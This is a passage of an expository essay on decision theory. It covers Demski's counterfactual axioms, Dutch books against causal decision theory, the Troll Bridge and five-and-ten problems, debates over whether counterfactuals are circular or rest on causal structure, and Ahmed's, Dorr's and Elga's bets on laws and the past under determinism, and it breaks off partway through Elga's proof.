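Demski writes C(A|B) for the counterfactual "if B were the case, A would be the case". His minimal axiom is that C(A|B) and B together imply A. Suppose a robot believes that if it took the five-dollar bill, it would have five dollars. If it takes the bill and has three dollars, the belief was false. Stalnaker had imposed a similar condition by requiring that the nearest world be the actual one when the if-clause is true.

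The axiom makes action counterfactuals testable, because an agent can make the if-clause true by taking the action. Once the agent has taken an action and seen the result, it can't believe that the action would lead to a different one. But the axiom doesn't constrain beliefs about actions the agent never takes, so a robot that takes the $5 bill every day can go on believing that taking the $10 bill would turn it to ash.

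Demski built what he called a permissive theory on this axiom. An agent that follows it always takes the action with the best counterfactual expectation. It needs no chicken rule, since a basic counterfactual has a value even when the action has probability 0. Any further axioms must be weak enough to let an agent rationally take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. One natural addition is that an action would lead to exactly one of two contradictory results. Demski was wary of adding many such rules because, with enough logic inside the counterfactuals, an agent that knew its own action could not suppose any other.

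The permissive agent tries an unpromising action only when it expects the information to be worth more than what it loses by trying, so it doesn't explore at random either. A robot that thought the ten-dollar bill was probably worthless, but wasn't sure, might take it once, since a good result would benefit it every day afterwards. Demski hoped to prove, but had not proved, that such an agent learns what it needs to if it knows that no action is catastrophic.

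Demski presented the permissive theory in order to reject it. He thought it plausible enough to state carefully, but he also thought a bookmaker could take money from anyone who used the freedom it allows.

### A bet that the agent buys and sells back

*Dutch-Booking CDT* contains an early version of this argument, which Demski replaced with a more rigorous one in October 2020. The argument is against any agent whose counterfactual expectation for some action differs from its conditional expectation, which is what the agent would expect on learning that it had taken the action.

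In a small version of Newcomb's problem, the first box holds 1 dollar. The second holds 10 dollars if a perfect predictor foresaw that the agent would take only that box, and nothing otherwise. Suppose the agent thinks it is equally likely to take one box or both. Its conditional expectation for taking both is 1 dollar, because the predictor would then have left the second box empty. If its counterfactuals follow CDT, its counterfactual expectation for taking both is 1 + 0.5 × 10 = 6 dollars, because the contents are already fixed and the second box is as likely to be full as empty.

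The bookmaker offers the agent a bet that pays 6 dollars minus the total amount in the boxes if the agent takes both, and nothing if it takes one.

1. Before choosing, the agent believes that if it takes both boxes it will find 1 dollar, so the bet will pay 5. The chance of this is one half, so the bet is worth $2.50. The agent buys it for $2.
2. While the agent is choosing, the bookmaker offers to buy the bet back for $1. The agent now judges its options by its counterfactuals. If it took both boxes, it would find 6 dollars on average, so the bet would be worth 6 − 6 = 0. If it took one box, the bet would also be worth nothing. It sells.
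3. The agent has paid $2 and received $1, so it is a dollar poorer whichever boxes it takes.

The bookmaker needs only the agent's two expectations and the probability of the action, all of which the agent also knows, and it follows the same plan whatever the agent does. Demski also considered the defense that the agent learns something between the two offers and sensibly changes its mind. But the agent observes nothing in that time. Even if it observed something, it would sell the bet back whatever it learned, so it should not have bought the bet.

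The loss shrinks with the probability of the action. If the agent were 99 percent sure that it would take only one box, the two expectations for taking both would be $10.90 and $1, but the bet would be worth 1 percent of the difference, or about ten cents. Demski also had to assume that buying the bet does not change what the agent is likely to do. When a reader questioned this assumption, Demski suggested scaling the payments down by a factor of a thousand to make them too small to affect the decision. He conceded that this was not completely convincing.

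*Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a single choice in which an agent that follows causal decision theory loses money on average. It then extends the example to a Dutch book whose bets come at different times.

### Where the agent's uncertainty comes from

Demski's argument only works if the agent gives some probability to an action just before deciding. Alex Mennen asked where that probability would come from, given that the decision procedure is deterministic.

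Random exploration might make a constructed counterfactual rational. Suppose the agent in the small Newcomb's problem means to take both boxes but 1 percent of the time slips and takes only one, and the predictor foresees the slips. Its counterfactual expectation for taking one box is 0.01 × 10 = 0.10 dollars, while its conditional expectation is 10. This time the bookmaker sells a bet that pays the agent's winnings minus 10 cents if the agent takes one box. The bet is worth about 10 cents in advance, and the agent buys it for 8. In 99 cases out of 100, the agent takes both boxes, sells the bet back for 4 cents and loses 4 cents overall. When it slips, it keeps the bet and gains $9.82, if it can still decide what to do with the bet. The agent therefore comes out about 6 cents ahead on average, so this is not a Dutch book.

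In Mennen's terms, the agent's counterfactual expectation is about what would happen if it chose an action as its plan. A slip is a different event, so that expectation gives the agent no reason to sell the bet after slipping.

The agent might instead be uncertain because it expects more information before it has to act. Its expectations can then change between the two offers, so the bet has to specify which expectations it refers to. If the bet refers to the earlier ones, the agent may have no reason to sell it back later. If the bet refers to the later ones, the agent won't buy it, because it pays only if the agent takes an action that looks inferior at the time, and the agent knows it won't do that.

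Demski agreed that the argument does not apply to an agent that knows what it will do, but he denied that a deterministic agent must know this. A logical inductor, for instance, is not certain of its own prices, so an agent that uses one may not know which action has the highest expectation until it acts. He added that CDT is meant for every kind of agent, including those that explore at random, and that those agents would accept the losing trades if they followed it.

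The first part of this reply seems right. The argument works best against an agent that hasn't finished its calculation, since no slip or later evidence explains its uncertainty. The second part is less convincing, because it is hard to see why an exploring agent's conditional and counterfactual expectations should be equal. Its conditional expectation describes what happens when it takes an action by accident, while its counterfactual expectation describes what would happen if it took the action as planned. Similarly, the agent that went right only after a cosmic ray struck it had an accurate expectation about going right, but only for damaged agents.

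Mennen's question also exposes a gap in the constraint. The five-and-ten problem causes trouble when an agent is certain, or nearly certain, that it will not take the ten. A bet on an action with probability 0 has no value, so no bookmaker can profit from the agent's beliefs about what would happen if it took the ten, however absurd they are.

Demski conjectured that an agent's counterfactual and conditional expectations for an action would eventually converge if the agent were patient and did not fear a trap. When the two expectations differ a great deal, the agent has something to learn by trying the action. It would therefore keep trying it occasionally, and the action's probability would not fall too quickly. If the agent does fear a trap, the expectations might differ forever. Demski described that position as "potentially rational but never defensible", since an agent with good information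 would never be in it.

### Supposing an action and learning of it

If the two expectations ought to be equal, an agent could use its conditional expectations instead of separate counterfactuals. The idea behind this, which Demski calls the inferential theory, is that an agent should work out the consequences of an action just as it would those of a new piece of information. An agent that reasons with probabilities updates on the action, as in EDT, while one that searches for proofs adds "I take this action" to its axioms and derives what follows.

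*Troll Bridge* compares the result with the smoking lesion, a standard objection to EDT. In that story, a lesion makes people enjoy smoking and also gives them cancer, but smoking itself is harmless. An agent that follows EDT may refuse to smoke because smoking would be a sign of the lesion, much as Nozick's son might avoid scholarship as a sign of his father's gene. An agent at the bridge likewise refuses to cross because crossing would be a sign that its logic is inconsistent. In the version for proof-searching agents, the troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses and arithmetic is inconsistent. This version is stranger because the agent reasons as though crossing could determine whether arithmetic is consistent.

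Demski concludes that almost any form of the inferential theory will fail on the Troll Bridge problem. Suppose an agent has proved that crossing the bridge leads to an explosion. If it then treats "I cross" as information, it can infer an explosion by elementary logic, so it judges crossing to be bad and doesn't cross. The Troll Bridge argument relies on the agent not crossing if such a proof exists.

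Making the agent less strict about logic, so that a proof moves its probabilities most of the way to 1 but not all the way, might block the step. Demski grants that this can work, but finds it unprincipled. An agent that ignores part of what it has proved can lose a little money to bookmakers, and the usual reasons for being coherent all favor making it stricter, which would leave it unable to cross.

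He was surprised that Taylor's nonrealism combined the subjective theory with the inferential one, because he thought the two theories began from very different intuitions. The bridge problem is easy on the subjective theory alone. The agent crosses because its counterfactual expectation for crossing can stay high whatever it has proved about the conditional.

### Equal in fact, different under a supposition

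Demski therefore had one argument that the two expectations must be equal and another that an agent must not calculate its counterfactuals from its conditionals. He reconciled them by requiring the expectations to agree in real situations but allowing them to differ in hypothetical ones.

Suppose that the agent's counterfactual and conditional expectations are both 10 for crossing and 0 for staying. A bookmaker can't exploit this agent. Repeating the Troll Bridge proof for it starts, as before, with the supposition that the agent's system proves that crossing leads to a payoff of −10. Under this supposition, the agent's conditional expectation for crossing falls to −10. Its counterfactual expectation doesn't have to change, so it can still be 10, and the agent crosses because crossing looks best.

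In the original proof, an agent in this position could have crossed only because of the chicken rule, so the troll was sure to blow up the bridge. Here the agent has crossed for a good reason, so we can no longer deduce an explosion from the supposition. That means we can't show that the bad conditional is true if it is provable, which we would need in order to apply Löb's theorem. Since this route to the proof fails, the agent's conditional expectation can stay at 10 as well. The disagreement that blocks the proof occurs only in the supposed situation, which never arises.

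*Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) recommends the same separation. In its account, the agent crosses based on its prior counterfactual expectations because the conditional reasoning rests on a contradiction.

A more determined troll could blow up the bridge whenever the agent's counterfactual and conditional expectations differ. Demski replies that this troll would punish every agent that doesn't choose as EDT recommends. Agents that follow EDT don't cross, so no agent could cross safely, and not crossing would be the right decision rather than a puzzling one.

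A reader suggested a troll that is harder to dismiss. An agent must work out its counterfactuals somehow, perhaps with a separate system of rules, X. The troll could blow up the bridge if X is inconsistent, and the agent could then carry out the old proof within X. Demski answered that the proof would not work if X were very weak, and his axioms were weak enough. But he agreed the concern was serious. Even a system that started without any logic could learn rules that behaved like logic, and the problem would return.

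The example also depends on an expectation of 10 that Demski wrote in by hand. Another agent could start with an expectation of −10 for crossing, stay on its side of the river and never see anything to contradict it. Demski called his example a proof of concept, and wanted what he called the restrictive theory, in which an agent would learn the right counterfactuals from experience. The theory's constraints would have to bring the two expectations together over time, at least where the agent gets good feedback, without forcing them to be equal at every moment, because then a proof about crossing would again dictate the counterfactual.

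### Newcomb's problem every day

To see why the permissive axiom is not enough, Demski considered an agent that faces the small Newcomb's problem repeatedly. The agent takes its expectations from a logical inductor that also has a market in counterfactuals. One share is worth what the agent would get by taking one box today, and another is worth what it would get by taking both.

Two hypotheses compete for influence over the prices. Let p be the market's probability that the agent will take one box.

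- On the physical hypothesis, the contents of the box do not depend on the choice. Taking one box would yield 10p, and taking both would yield 1 + 10p.
- On the logical hypothesis, the prediction changes with the choice. Taking one box would yield 10, and taking both would yield 1.

Suppose traders who believe the physical hypothesis have most of the money. The agent usually takes both boxes, since that always looks a dollar better. When the market assigns this a probability near 1, p is close to 0 and both hypotheses value taking both boxes at about 1 dollar. The agent gets 1 dollar, so neither side was wrong about the action the agent took. They disagree about taking one box, which the agent did not do.

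The disagreement should matter on days when the market can't predict what the agent will do, perhaps because the agent is considering an experiment. If p is 0.5, the physical hypothesis gives 5 dollars for taking one box and 6 for taking both. The logical hypothesis gives 10 and 1, and it will be exactly right about whichever action the agent takes, so it seems that its supporters should make money.

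The table gives the prices if the physical hypothesis continues to set them:

| Share | Price before the choice | Price if the agent takes one box | Price if it takes both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff from taking one box | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| Payoff from taking both | 6 | 11 | 1 |

A trader who believes the logical hypothesis buys the first share, which looks too cheap, and bets against the second, which looks too expensive. Suppose the agent takes one box and finds 10 dollars. By the minimal axiom, the first share must now be worth 10, so the trader gains 5. But the dominant traders, having learned that the agent took one box, conclude that the second box was full all along and that taking both would have yielded 11. The price of the second share therefore rises from 6 to 11, and the trader loses 5. If the agent instead takes both boxes, the trader gains 5 on the second share and loses 5 on the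 first.

So the trader breaks even, despite being right every day about the only observed result. The axiom settles the bet on what happened, but the richest traders' opinions determine the price of the outcome that didn't happen. The agent can keep taking both boxes and getting 1 dollar a day when it could have been getting 10.

Demski did not prove that this must happen. A reader objected that the price of the untaken option did not have to move. If a market maker kept it constant, nobody would gain or lose on that share, and the logical traders would profit from the other one. Demski replied that he had tried and failed to show that the physical hypothesis would lose out, and that he would be glad if the reader were right.

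Eisenstat had once defended the permissive agent's attitude. He suggested that the predictor might fill the box when the agent takes one box as an experiment, but leave it empty if the agent took one box for the money. The agent takes one box only as an experiment, so its experience can't rule this out. Demski accepted that no agent could learn the truth about such a predictor, but he did not think this justified a way of learning that also fails with an ordinary predictor.

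### Bets that ignore a proof

Conditional bets would restore the logical hypothesis's advantage, because bets on the action the agent does not take are void. The trader in the example then gains 5 dollars whichever action the agent takes, and the supporters of the physical hypothesis eventually run out of money.

The drawback of voiding the bets, as in Garrabrant's market for the five-and-ten problem, is that conditional bets reward accuracy only about actions the agent sometimes takes.

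The Troll Bridge problem also returns. In a logical inductor, a trader assembles a conditional bet from ordinary shares. Once the theorem prover outputs a proof that crossing leads to an explosion, shares in "the agent crosses and the bridge survives" immediately become worthless, whether or not the agent ever crosses. The conditional expectation for crossing then collapses too.

Demski's tentative solution was a new kind of contract that traders cannot take apart. It would pay out only if the agent crossed, and would return the stake otherwise. A trader who relied on the proof would make money only if the agent crossed and the bridge exploded. If the agent crossed safely day after day, that trader would lose money to traders who relied on experience. Demski admitted that this "sounds like a huge hack". It would mean giving up the standard formula for conditional probability even where the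 formula gives a definite answer, which he thought more radical than anything philosophers had proposed for events with probability 0. He expected the agent would still need the chicken rule, but thought it could pass Troll Bridge because it might also cross for the right reason.

The alternative was to find further axioms for the counterfactuals that would favor the logical hypothesis but still let the agent cross the bridge. Demski listed this as an open problem, along with what agents of either kind are guaranteed to learn. He expected none of these theories to handle counterfactual mugging, where the agent has to follow a policy it chose before seeing how the coin lands.

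He also suggested that people could supply some of the missing feedback. An agent never sees the results of the actions it rejects, but a human supervisor could review its counterfactual expectations and correct those that seem badly wrong. This might help a robot that thinks the ten-dollar bill is worthless. The supervisor has not seen the result of the untaken action either, so the robot would be learning to share the supervisor's counterfactual expectations.

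A reader later outlined a theory meant to cross the bridge and cooperate with a copy of itself. The theory did not account for learning, and whether it would take one box or two in Newcomb's problem depended on how the problem was written down. Demski returned to a related question, whether an agent that can change itself would keep its way of making decisions. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches, for several versions of UDT, conditions under which agents that maximize expected utility preserve their properties over time.

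## Whether counterfactuals are circular or rest on causal structure, 2019 to 2022

Demski's coherence rules allow an agent to hold very odd beliefs about actions it never takes, and Chris Leong asked why people seldom hold such beliefs. If people construct their counterfactuals, something must keep them from constructing crazy ones. Someone deciding whether to publish a blog post, for example, doesn't expect the world to explode if they do, and doesn't fill in the future with randomly generated events.

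### Why people avoid crazy counterfactuals

David Lewis held that other possible worlds are as real as ours. Leong thought this absurd and concluded that counterfactuals belong at least partly to an agent's map, and not just to the territory, the world itself. The argument continues as follows:

1. People put things in their maps because they are useful, so what is wrong with a crazy counterfactual is that it is less useful.
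2. It is less useful because an agent that relied on it could expect worse outcomes.
3. "Worse" compares different worlds, and at most one of them is the actual world.
4. To make the comparison, we have to decide which worlds are possible. Someone could make a crazy choice here too, such as our own world, a world with unicorns and fountains of gold, and no others.
5. We reject that choice because an agent that used it would do badly. But we mean that it would do badly in the worlds we ourselves consider possible, so we have assumed what we were trying to justify.

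Leong adds that an agent with a given set of possible worlds will approve of agents that use the same set. It will think that agents with a different set choose worse, except where the difference doesn't affect the choice.

This approval is easy to get, since both robots at the identical tables chose well by their own standards. The robot that took the ten-dollar bill thinks the ten was worth more than the five, while the robot that took the five thinks the ten would have got it nothing. The robot with five dollars could learn from seeing the other leave with ten, but only if it already believes that the other's result is evidence of what it would have got by taking the ten.

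Leong accepts the circularity, citing Yudkowsky's argument that circular justification can be acceptable. The alternative is to reach a claim with no justification, which Leong does not think is better. Leong compares the view to Immanuel Kant's theory that the mind imposes certain basic concepts on experience. Kant thought we could know the nature of space and time without evidence, and Einstein's theory of relativity later showed the danger of that. Leong therefore wants starting assumptions that evidence can revise. But we could hardly begin to reason without some notion of possibility, since even a physics exercise may ask us to imagine a frictionless ball.

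Leong admitted that this did not lead to a concrete theory of counterfactuals. There were far too many ways to make a circle consistent, and Leong had "almost no idea" how to handle circular reasoning in general. This gap is serious for the robot that takes the five, because its beliefs are also consistent. Leong suggested that agents could test their counterfactuals by acting and checking their predictions, but this robot never takes the action that would prove it wrong.

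One reader thought the circularity was not special to counterfactuals, because any attempt to justify a standard has to use some standard. Another thought that we reject crazy counterfactuals because of their content. On this view, "If the Earth were a flat disk, the north pole would be in the center" is nonsense because of everything else we know about the Earth, and we don't need a general rule for building counterfactuals to explain that. This is a good answer to the exploding blog post, since we know a lot about blog posts and explosions. It helps less with the robot, which uses its knowledge that it will take the five to show that the ten is worthless. We would still have to say which knowledge the robot should set aside.

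### Scoring the theories

An independent measure of how well agents do would remove the circularity. Caspar Oesterheld, who had helped devise the bets that extract money from followers of CDT, pointed out that decision theorists have not agreed on one. He suggested that finding one may be "decision theory-complete", by analogy with complete problems in computer science, which are the hardest in their class. Choosing a measure would probably be as hard as choosing a decision theory, because each plausible measure corresponds fairly closely to a theory.

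Newcomb's problem illustrates this correspondence, since EDT and CDT make different comparisons using the same records of who won what. EDT compares the average winnings of the people who made each choice, and those who took one box won far more. CDT compares what each person won with what they would have received from the same two boxes by choosing differently, and everyone who took one box missed out on a thousand dollars.

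In *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, Wells distinguishes between doing well because of one's opportunities and because of one's decisions. Defenders of CDT can then attribute the one-boxers' wealth to opportunity, since the one-boxers faced a full box. Wells constructs a different problem to argue that EDT's followers are the ones who should have to explain why they aren't rich. Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, wants a closer connection between rationality and success, but agrees that the one-boxers' winnings do not vindicate EDT, because EDT's success does not carry over to other problems.

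Testing the theories against one another in a simulated world would not settle which is better either, because someone would have to decide how often each problem came up. *Decision Theory Anti-realism* draws the strongest conclusion, that there is no well-defined fact about which decision theory is better. It compares the debate to one about the best programming language.

That conclusion is too strong if it is meant to cover the five-and-ten problem. Agents that take the ten have more money on average, and anyone comparing the two bills will also favor the ten. Only the robot's own conditional favors the five. The lack of a neutral score therefore matters most where the payoff depends on a prediction or a copy.

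### Real causes and invented alternatives

On January 1, 2022, Leong offered $1,000 for the best post about the idea that counterfactuals make sense only from a perspective that already uses them. This is a stronger claim than that we need counterfactuals to justify counterfactuals, and Leong considered the objection that the stronger claim does not follow from the weaker one. Leong replied that someone without the concept could manipulate the symbols but could not understand what they were doing, since even the instructions would include rules like "if given this string, do that". The example is not convincing, because such a rule only specifies what to return on a given input, which Taylor had counted as an ordinary logical fact.

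The prize went to tailcalled (2022) for *Some thoughts on "The Nature of Counterfactuals"*, which argues that people made up counterfactuals but not causality. The known laws of physics let us calculate the past from the present as well as the future, so they don't by themselves determine which way causation runs. To find a direction, tailcalled uses entropy, roughly a measure of disorder. The universe began with very low entropy and has been growing more disordered. If it had instead started from its final state and run backward, that final state would have to be one of the very rare ones that lead back to an orderly beginning. A history picked at random from all those the laws permit would almost certainly not have such a steady trend. The simplest explanation, tailcalled argues, is that the universe started in an orderly state and each moment produced the next.

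Counterfactuals are then altered copies of this causal system, as in Pearl's interventions, and people use them as a convenient way to study its structure. Expecting a blog post to destroy the world is crazy because it gets the causes wrong. This account answers Leong's question without first ranking agents by their success.

It doesn't specify where to make the alteration. In tailcalled's example, someone with a cup of tea on the table can correctly think "I could drink that", while a person in another building who thought so would be wrong. As with McCarthy and Hayes's disconnected machines, the answer depends on where we draw the boundary around the agent, and the right boundary differs between agents.

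Next, tailcalled tries to show that a programmer should want an AI system to reason causally. Let f(code) be the way the world turns out if the programmer installs a given program. Two programs behave identically except that the second follows CDT in some situations where the first does not. CDT picks the action with the highest expected utility, so the programmer should expect a better result from installing the second. The proof requires three assumptions:

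- The program affects the world only through its outputs. If its code is also on a public website, others can read it and predict what it will do, which creates problems like Newcomb's.
- The program has unlimited computing power, since following CDT exactly would take an enormous amount of calculation.
- The programmer cares only about the consequences of installing the program.

None of these is realistic, as tailcalled acknowledged. Martín Soto objected in a comment that the argument was circular anyway, because saying that one program outperforms another already requires a way to score them. The programmer also treats the world as something outside themselves, as Alexei treats his video game in Demski and Garrabrant's survey. But the programmer is part of the world and will install only one program, so f(code) is itself a counterfactual for every other program. The proof shows that someone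 who already accepts counterfactuals about which program to install should also accept counterfactuals about what that program does.

### Selection without a chooser

Evolution offers a way around this because it works on real organisms rather than imagined ones. Many organisms with slightly different DNA are born, and some leave more descendants than others. So tailcalled can report that agents that reasoned causally became more common, rather than recommend that agents reason causally.

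The same thing could happen to our robots. Suppose a factory builds new robots of each design in proportion to the money that the previous generation of that design earned. It starts with equal numbers of robots that take the five and robots that take the ten. The ratio of the second design to the first doubles every generation, so after ten generations there are 1,024 robots that take the ten for every one that takes the five. We can describe this without saying what any robot would have earned if it had acted differently, but we might still want to say that the second design spread because it took the ten. Tailcalled also found the causal description more enlightening, and accepted that it might bring back some of Leong's circularity.

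Selection favors designs by what they do, so it affects what they believe only indirectly. One robot might take the ten-dollar bill because it expects five dollars from the five and ten from the ten, and another because it expects the five-dollar bill to explode. Both earn ten dollars every time, so the factory builds them in equal numbers. In a footnote to *Some thoughts on "The Nature of Counterfactuals"*, tailcalled similarly conceded that the proof would not distinguish CDT from another theory that always gave the same results.

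Selection also probably would not favor CDT when others can predict the agents. Suppose the factory's robots face Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor that reads their programs. Robots that take one box earn a million dollars and robots that take both earn a thousand, so the ratio of one-boxers to two-boxers grows a thousandfold in one generation. The proof excludes this case by assuming that the program affects the world only through its outputs, and tailcalled expected that relaxing the assumption would lead to some variant of CDT.

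Learning within an agent's lifetime raises the same doubt. Oesterheld (2018), in *Doing what has worked well in the past*, shows that an agent that repeats whatever has worked best for it ends up following EDT. If a predictor has anticipated each of the agent's past choices, one-boxing has earned more, so the agent keeps one-boxing. An agent's history of success can therefore support different kinds of counterfactual, depending on the situations it has faced.

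### A resistor in two circuits

John Wentworth had examined how much of this depends on the world in *Is Causality in the Map or the Territory?* (2019). He took his example from another writer, who had used it to argue that people's thinking about causes is not rooted in physics. When a 1,000-ohm resistor is connected to a supply that maintains one volt, a current of one milliamp flows, and an engineer would say that the voltage causes the current. If the same resistor is connected instead to a source that maintains a current of one milliamp, there is again one volt across it, but the engineer would say that the current causes the voltage.

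The measurements are identical, so it might seem that the engineer has added the direction of causation. Wentworth replied that the two circuits respond differently to changes. If we replace the resistor with one of 2,000 ohms, Ohm's law gives these results:

| | Voltage supply | Current source |
|---|---|---|
| Original resistor | 1 volt, 1 milliamp | 1 volt, 1 milliamp |
| New resistor | 1 volt, 0.5 milliamps | 2 volts, 1 milliamp |

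The mistake was to look only at the resistor, when the supply is also part of the actual circuit. We can make the swap and read the meters.

We still have to choose which questions to ask, and Wentworth regarded that choice as mainly a property of the map. But some families of questions take much less information to answer than others, and that depends on the territory. A few numbers for each component are enough to predict every voltage and current in a circuit, including what they would be after many possible changes. Finding a few voltages, the masses of a few components, and the remainder when the number of protons in a wire is divided by three would take separate information for each. Wentworth called families of the first kind natural, and thought they lead to natural causal models.

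A reader objected that unless someone actually swaps the resistor, "we can swap it" is another counterfactual. Wentworth agreed that counterfactuals ultimately belong in the map, but said they are much less subjective than that suggests, because a map has to match the territory to be useful. This requirement greatly constrains counterfactuals, as it does probabilities.

Wentworth also discussed thermostats. Inside a heating system, temperature and fuel affect each other in a loop, but to someone turning the dial, the dial sets the temperature. He suspected that when a system behaves as though its causes ran in a different direction, it usually contains a controller or a model of some part of itself. Newcomb's predictor fits this description because its model of the agent makes a box filled yesterday behave as though its contents depended on a choice made today.

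### Swapping the agent

One of tailcalled's readers suggested that self-reference causes the trouble and that people mistakenly blame counterfactuals. Asking what would happen if a battery were fully charged creates no paradox, because we are not asking about ourselves. Tailcalled liked this diagnosis. The resistor is an equally easy case, and the nearest equivalent for a robot would be to replace the one on the table with one that acts differently.

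*Why are counterfactuals elusive?* describes a method of answering counterfactuals with physics, which is to replace one chunk of atoms with another and continue running the laws, even though nothing in nature would make the replacement. Physics gives a definite answer for any particular replacement, but people's counterfactuals change variables in their heads, and these variables do not correspond neatly to atoms. To ask how a picnic would have gone in the rain, we could insert a rain cloud into the sky, but the guests would be alarmed by a cloud that came from nowhere. To ask what would have happened if Mr. Smith had won the election, we could change the final count, the votes, or the voters' minds, and each change has side effects we didn't intend.

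"If the robot had decided to take the ten" is just as ambiguous, since we could change its output, its scores or its whole program. In the five-and-ten problem this doesn't matter, because every such change ends with the robot holding ten dollars. Wentworth's natural families give a further reason to reject the spurious conditional. "Whoever takes a bill gets its face value" is a short rule that holds for every robot we might put at the table, while "taking the ten gets you nothing" holds only for robots that leave the ten. The robot's proof is still valid, but its conclusion is useless for choosing between the bills.

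This criterion doesn't resolve Newcomb's problem. Taking both boxes pays better if we replace the agent after the predictor has read its program, and taking one box pays better if we replace it before. The rules for late and early replacement are both short, and each correctly predicts the results of a family of experiments that someone could run. The causal structure of the world determines the results of both kinds of experiment, but it doesn't determine which kind the agent is asking about when it wonders what would happen if it chose differently.

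## Philosophers on choice under deterministic laws, 2013 to 2026

The question of what to hold fixed arises even without a predictor or a copy. Suppose the laws of nature are deterministic and you have just put your hand down on your desk. The laws and the state of the world a million years ago together guarantee that you did. If you had raised your hand instead, either something would have violated the laws or the distant past would have been different. Both sound wrong, since raising a hand does not change physics or history. But to apply CDT, you need to know what would have happened. Arif Ahmed designed bets on which CDT gives bad advice if you accept the first answer, and in an adapted version of one of them it gives bad advice if you accept the second.

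### Lewis on breaking the laws

David Lewis accepted that a law would have failed. In a 1981 paper, "Are We Free to Break the Laws?", he described putting his own hand down on his desk, an act he called free but predetermined. He then distinguished two claims:

- He was able to do something such that, if he had done it, a law would have been broken.
- He was able to break a law.

Lewis accepted the weaker claim, that he could have raised his hand and that a law would have been broken if he had. He denied the stronger claim, that he could have broken a law. Someone who can throw a stone through a window can break the window, because the throw would cause the breaking. Someone who could throw a stone faster than light could break a law in the same sense. But if Lewis had raised his hand, the violation would have been a tiny miracle shortly before, which led him to raise it. Raising his hand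 would neither have violated a law nor caused a violation.

This compatibilist reading of "could have done otherwise" makes the miracle seem harmless, but the miracle becomes harder to ignore when money depends on it.

### A bet on the laws

McNamara, in *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism*, works through two of Ahmed's cases. In one, L is the claim that certain deterministic regularities are exceptionless laws of nature. Adam Elga, in *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, gives Newtonian mechanics as an example. You are almost certain of L and know that you can't affect whether it is true. You bet on L by raising your hand and against it by keeping your hand down.

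| | L is true | L is false |
|---|---|---|
| Raise your hand | $1 | $0 |
| Keep it down | $0 | $1 |

It seems obvious that you should raise your hand. To see what CDT recommends with Lewis's counterfactuals, suppose you are 99 percent sure of L and think you are equally likely to do either, whether or not L is true. There are three cases:

- L is true and you raise your hand (probability 0.495). You win $1. If you had kept your hand down, a miracle would have made L false, so you would have won $1 that way too.
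- L is true and you keep your hand down (probability 0.495). You get nothing. If you had raised your hand, a miracle would have made L false, so you would still have got nothing.
- L is false, and would be false whatever you did (probability 0.01). Keeping your hand down pays $1 and raising it pays nothing.

Raising your hand is therefore worth 49.5 cents and keeping it down 50.5 cents, so under CDT you should bet against a claim that you are 99 percent sure is true.

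### A bet on the past

In the other case, H is a detailed description of the world at some time in the distant past. You know that H and L together determine that you raise your hand. If H is false, L determines that you keep it down.

| | H is true | H is false |
|---|---|---|
| Raise your hand | Win $1 | Lose $10 |
| Keep it down | Win $10 | Lose $1 |

Lewis's nearest worlds share our past until just before the choice, so CDT treats H as fixed. If h is the probability of H, raising your hand is worth h − 10(1 − h) = 11h − 10 dollars. Keeping it down is worth 10h − (1 − h) = 11h − 1 dollars, always $9 more. Yet if L is true, everyone who raises a hand wins a dollar and everyone who keeps it down loses one. CDT can therefore lead an agent who is certain of L to take a bet that the agent is certain to lose. In *Causal Decision Theory is False* (2010), Ahmed had already argued that a case of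 this kind refutes the theory.

Adding $10 to every payoff turns this into a small Newcomb's problem, with the distant past in place of the box. Raising your hand pays $11 if H is true and nothing otherwise, while keeping it down pays $9 more in either case. Elga points out that the usual argument for taking both boxes applies here too, so defenders of CDT have some reason to keep their hands down.

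Schwarz does, in effect, keep his hand down. In *Fixing the Past and the Laws (EDC, ch.5)*, he shares Ahmed's judgment about the bet on the laws but not about the bet on the past, which he thinks Ahmed's wording makes look worse than it is. Ahmed first describes it as a bet that the past causes you to lower your hand. That claim implies that you will lower your hand, so its truth is not clearly outside your control. But a bet on how particles were arranged long ago looks more like Newcomb's problem.

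### Changing the past instead

In 2016, Cian Dorr gave another account of the nearest worlds. On his view, the laws would have held and large-scale history would have been the same, but microscopic details would have differed all the way back. In one of his examples, Frank has spent his career defending a true deterministic law and is debating Nancy, who thinks the law has exceptions. Dorr finds it absurd that, on Lewis's account, Nancy would have been right if someone had put a glass of water on Frank's lectern.

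His account handles both of Ahmed's bets well. L stays true whichever way you bet, so you should bet on it. In the past bet, if you kept your hand down, L would still hold, so H would be false and you would lose a dollar.

But Gallow (2022), in *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking*, describes another bet about the past that is a problem for Dorr's account. You are certain that the universe began in state c. The first bet pays $10 if it did and nothing if it didn't. The second pays $1 if it did and $11 if it didn't. On Dorr's account, if you take the first bet, you must think that the second would have paid $11, because the universe would have begun differently. If you take the second, you must think that the first would have paid nothing. CDT therefore recommends the second bet, even though you know that it pays $1 and the first pays $10. Dorr has suggested that such situations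 are too outlandish for our judgments about them to be reliable.

Ahmed's *Causal Decision Theory: A Counterexample* (2013) argues that CDT can escape the objection only through a change that entails incompatibilism. Another reply is that an agent facing such a bet can't see itself as free, so it has no genuine decision to make. McNamara rejects that reply because he wants to combine CDT with compatibilism.

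In *Decision-making under determinism*, Schwarz traces the difficulty to the rule that you should hold fixed whatever you don't control. The rule covers the past and the laws, but you can't hold both fixed and still vary your choice.

### Elga's proof

Elga proved that the problem doesn't depend on Lewis's or Dorr's account of counterfactuals. He considered the laws bet alongside a larger version of the past bet, in which raising your hand pays a million dollars if H is true, and keeping it down pays a thousand dollars more than raising it, whether or not H is true. Most defenders of CDT want to raise their hands in the laws bet and keep them down in the larger past bet.

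An agent compares two acts by supposing each in turn, which gives it one set of probabilities for a raised hand and another for a lowered one. Elga assumes that impossible combinations keep a probability of 0. Under the supposition that your hand is up, L can't be true while H is false. Under the supposition that it is down, L and H can't both be true. Fusco, in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, sets out the algebra, which we can rearrange as follows:

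1. Raising your hand is better in the laws bet only if P(L, supposing up) is greater than P(not L, supposing down).
2. With your hand up, L is true only if H is. So P(H, supposing up) is at least P(L, supposing up).
3. With your hand down, H is true only if L is false. So P(not L, supposing down) is at least P(H, supposing down).
4. Therefore, P(H, supposing up) is greater than P(H, supposing down).

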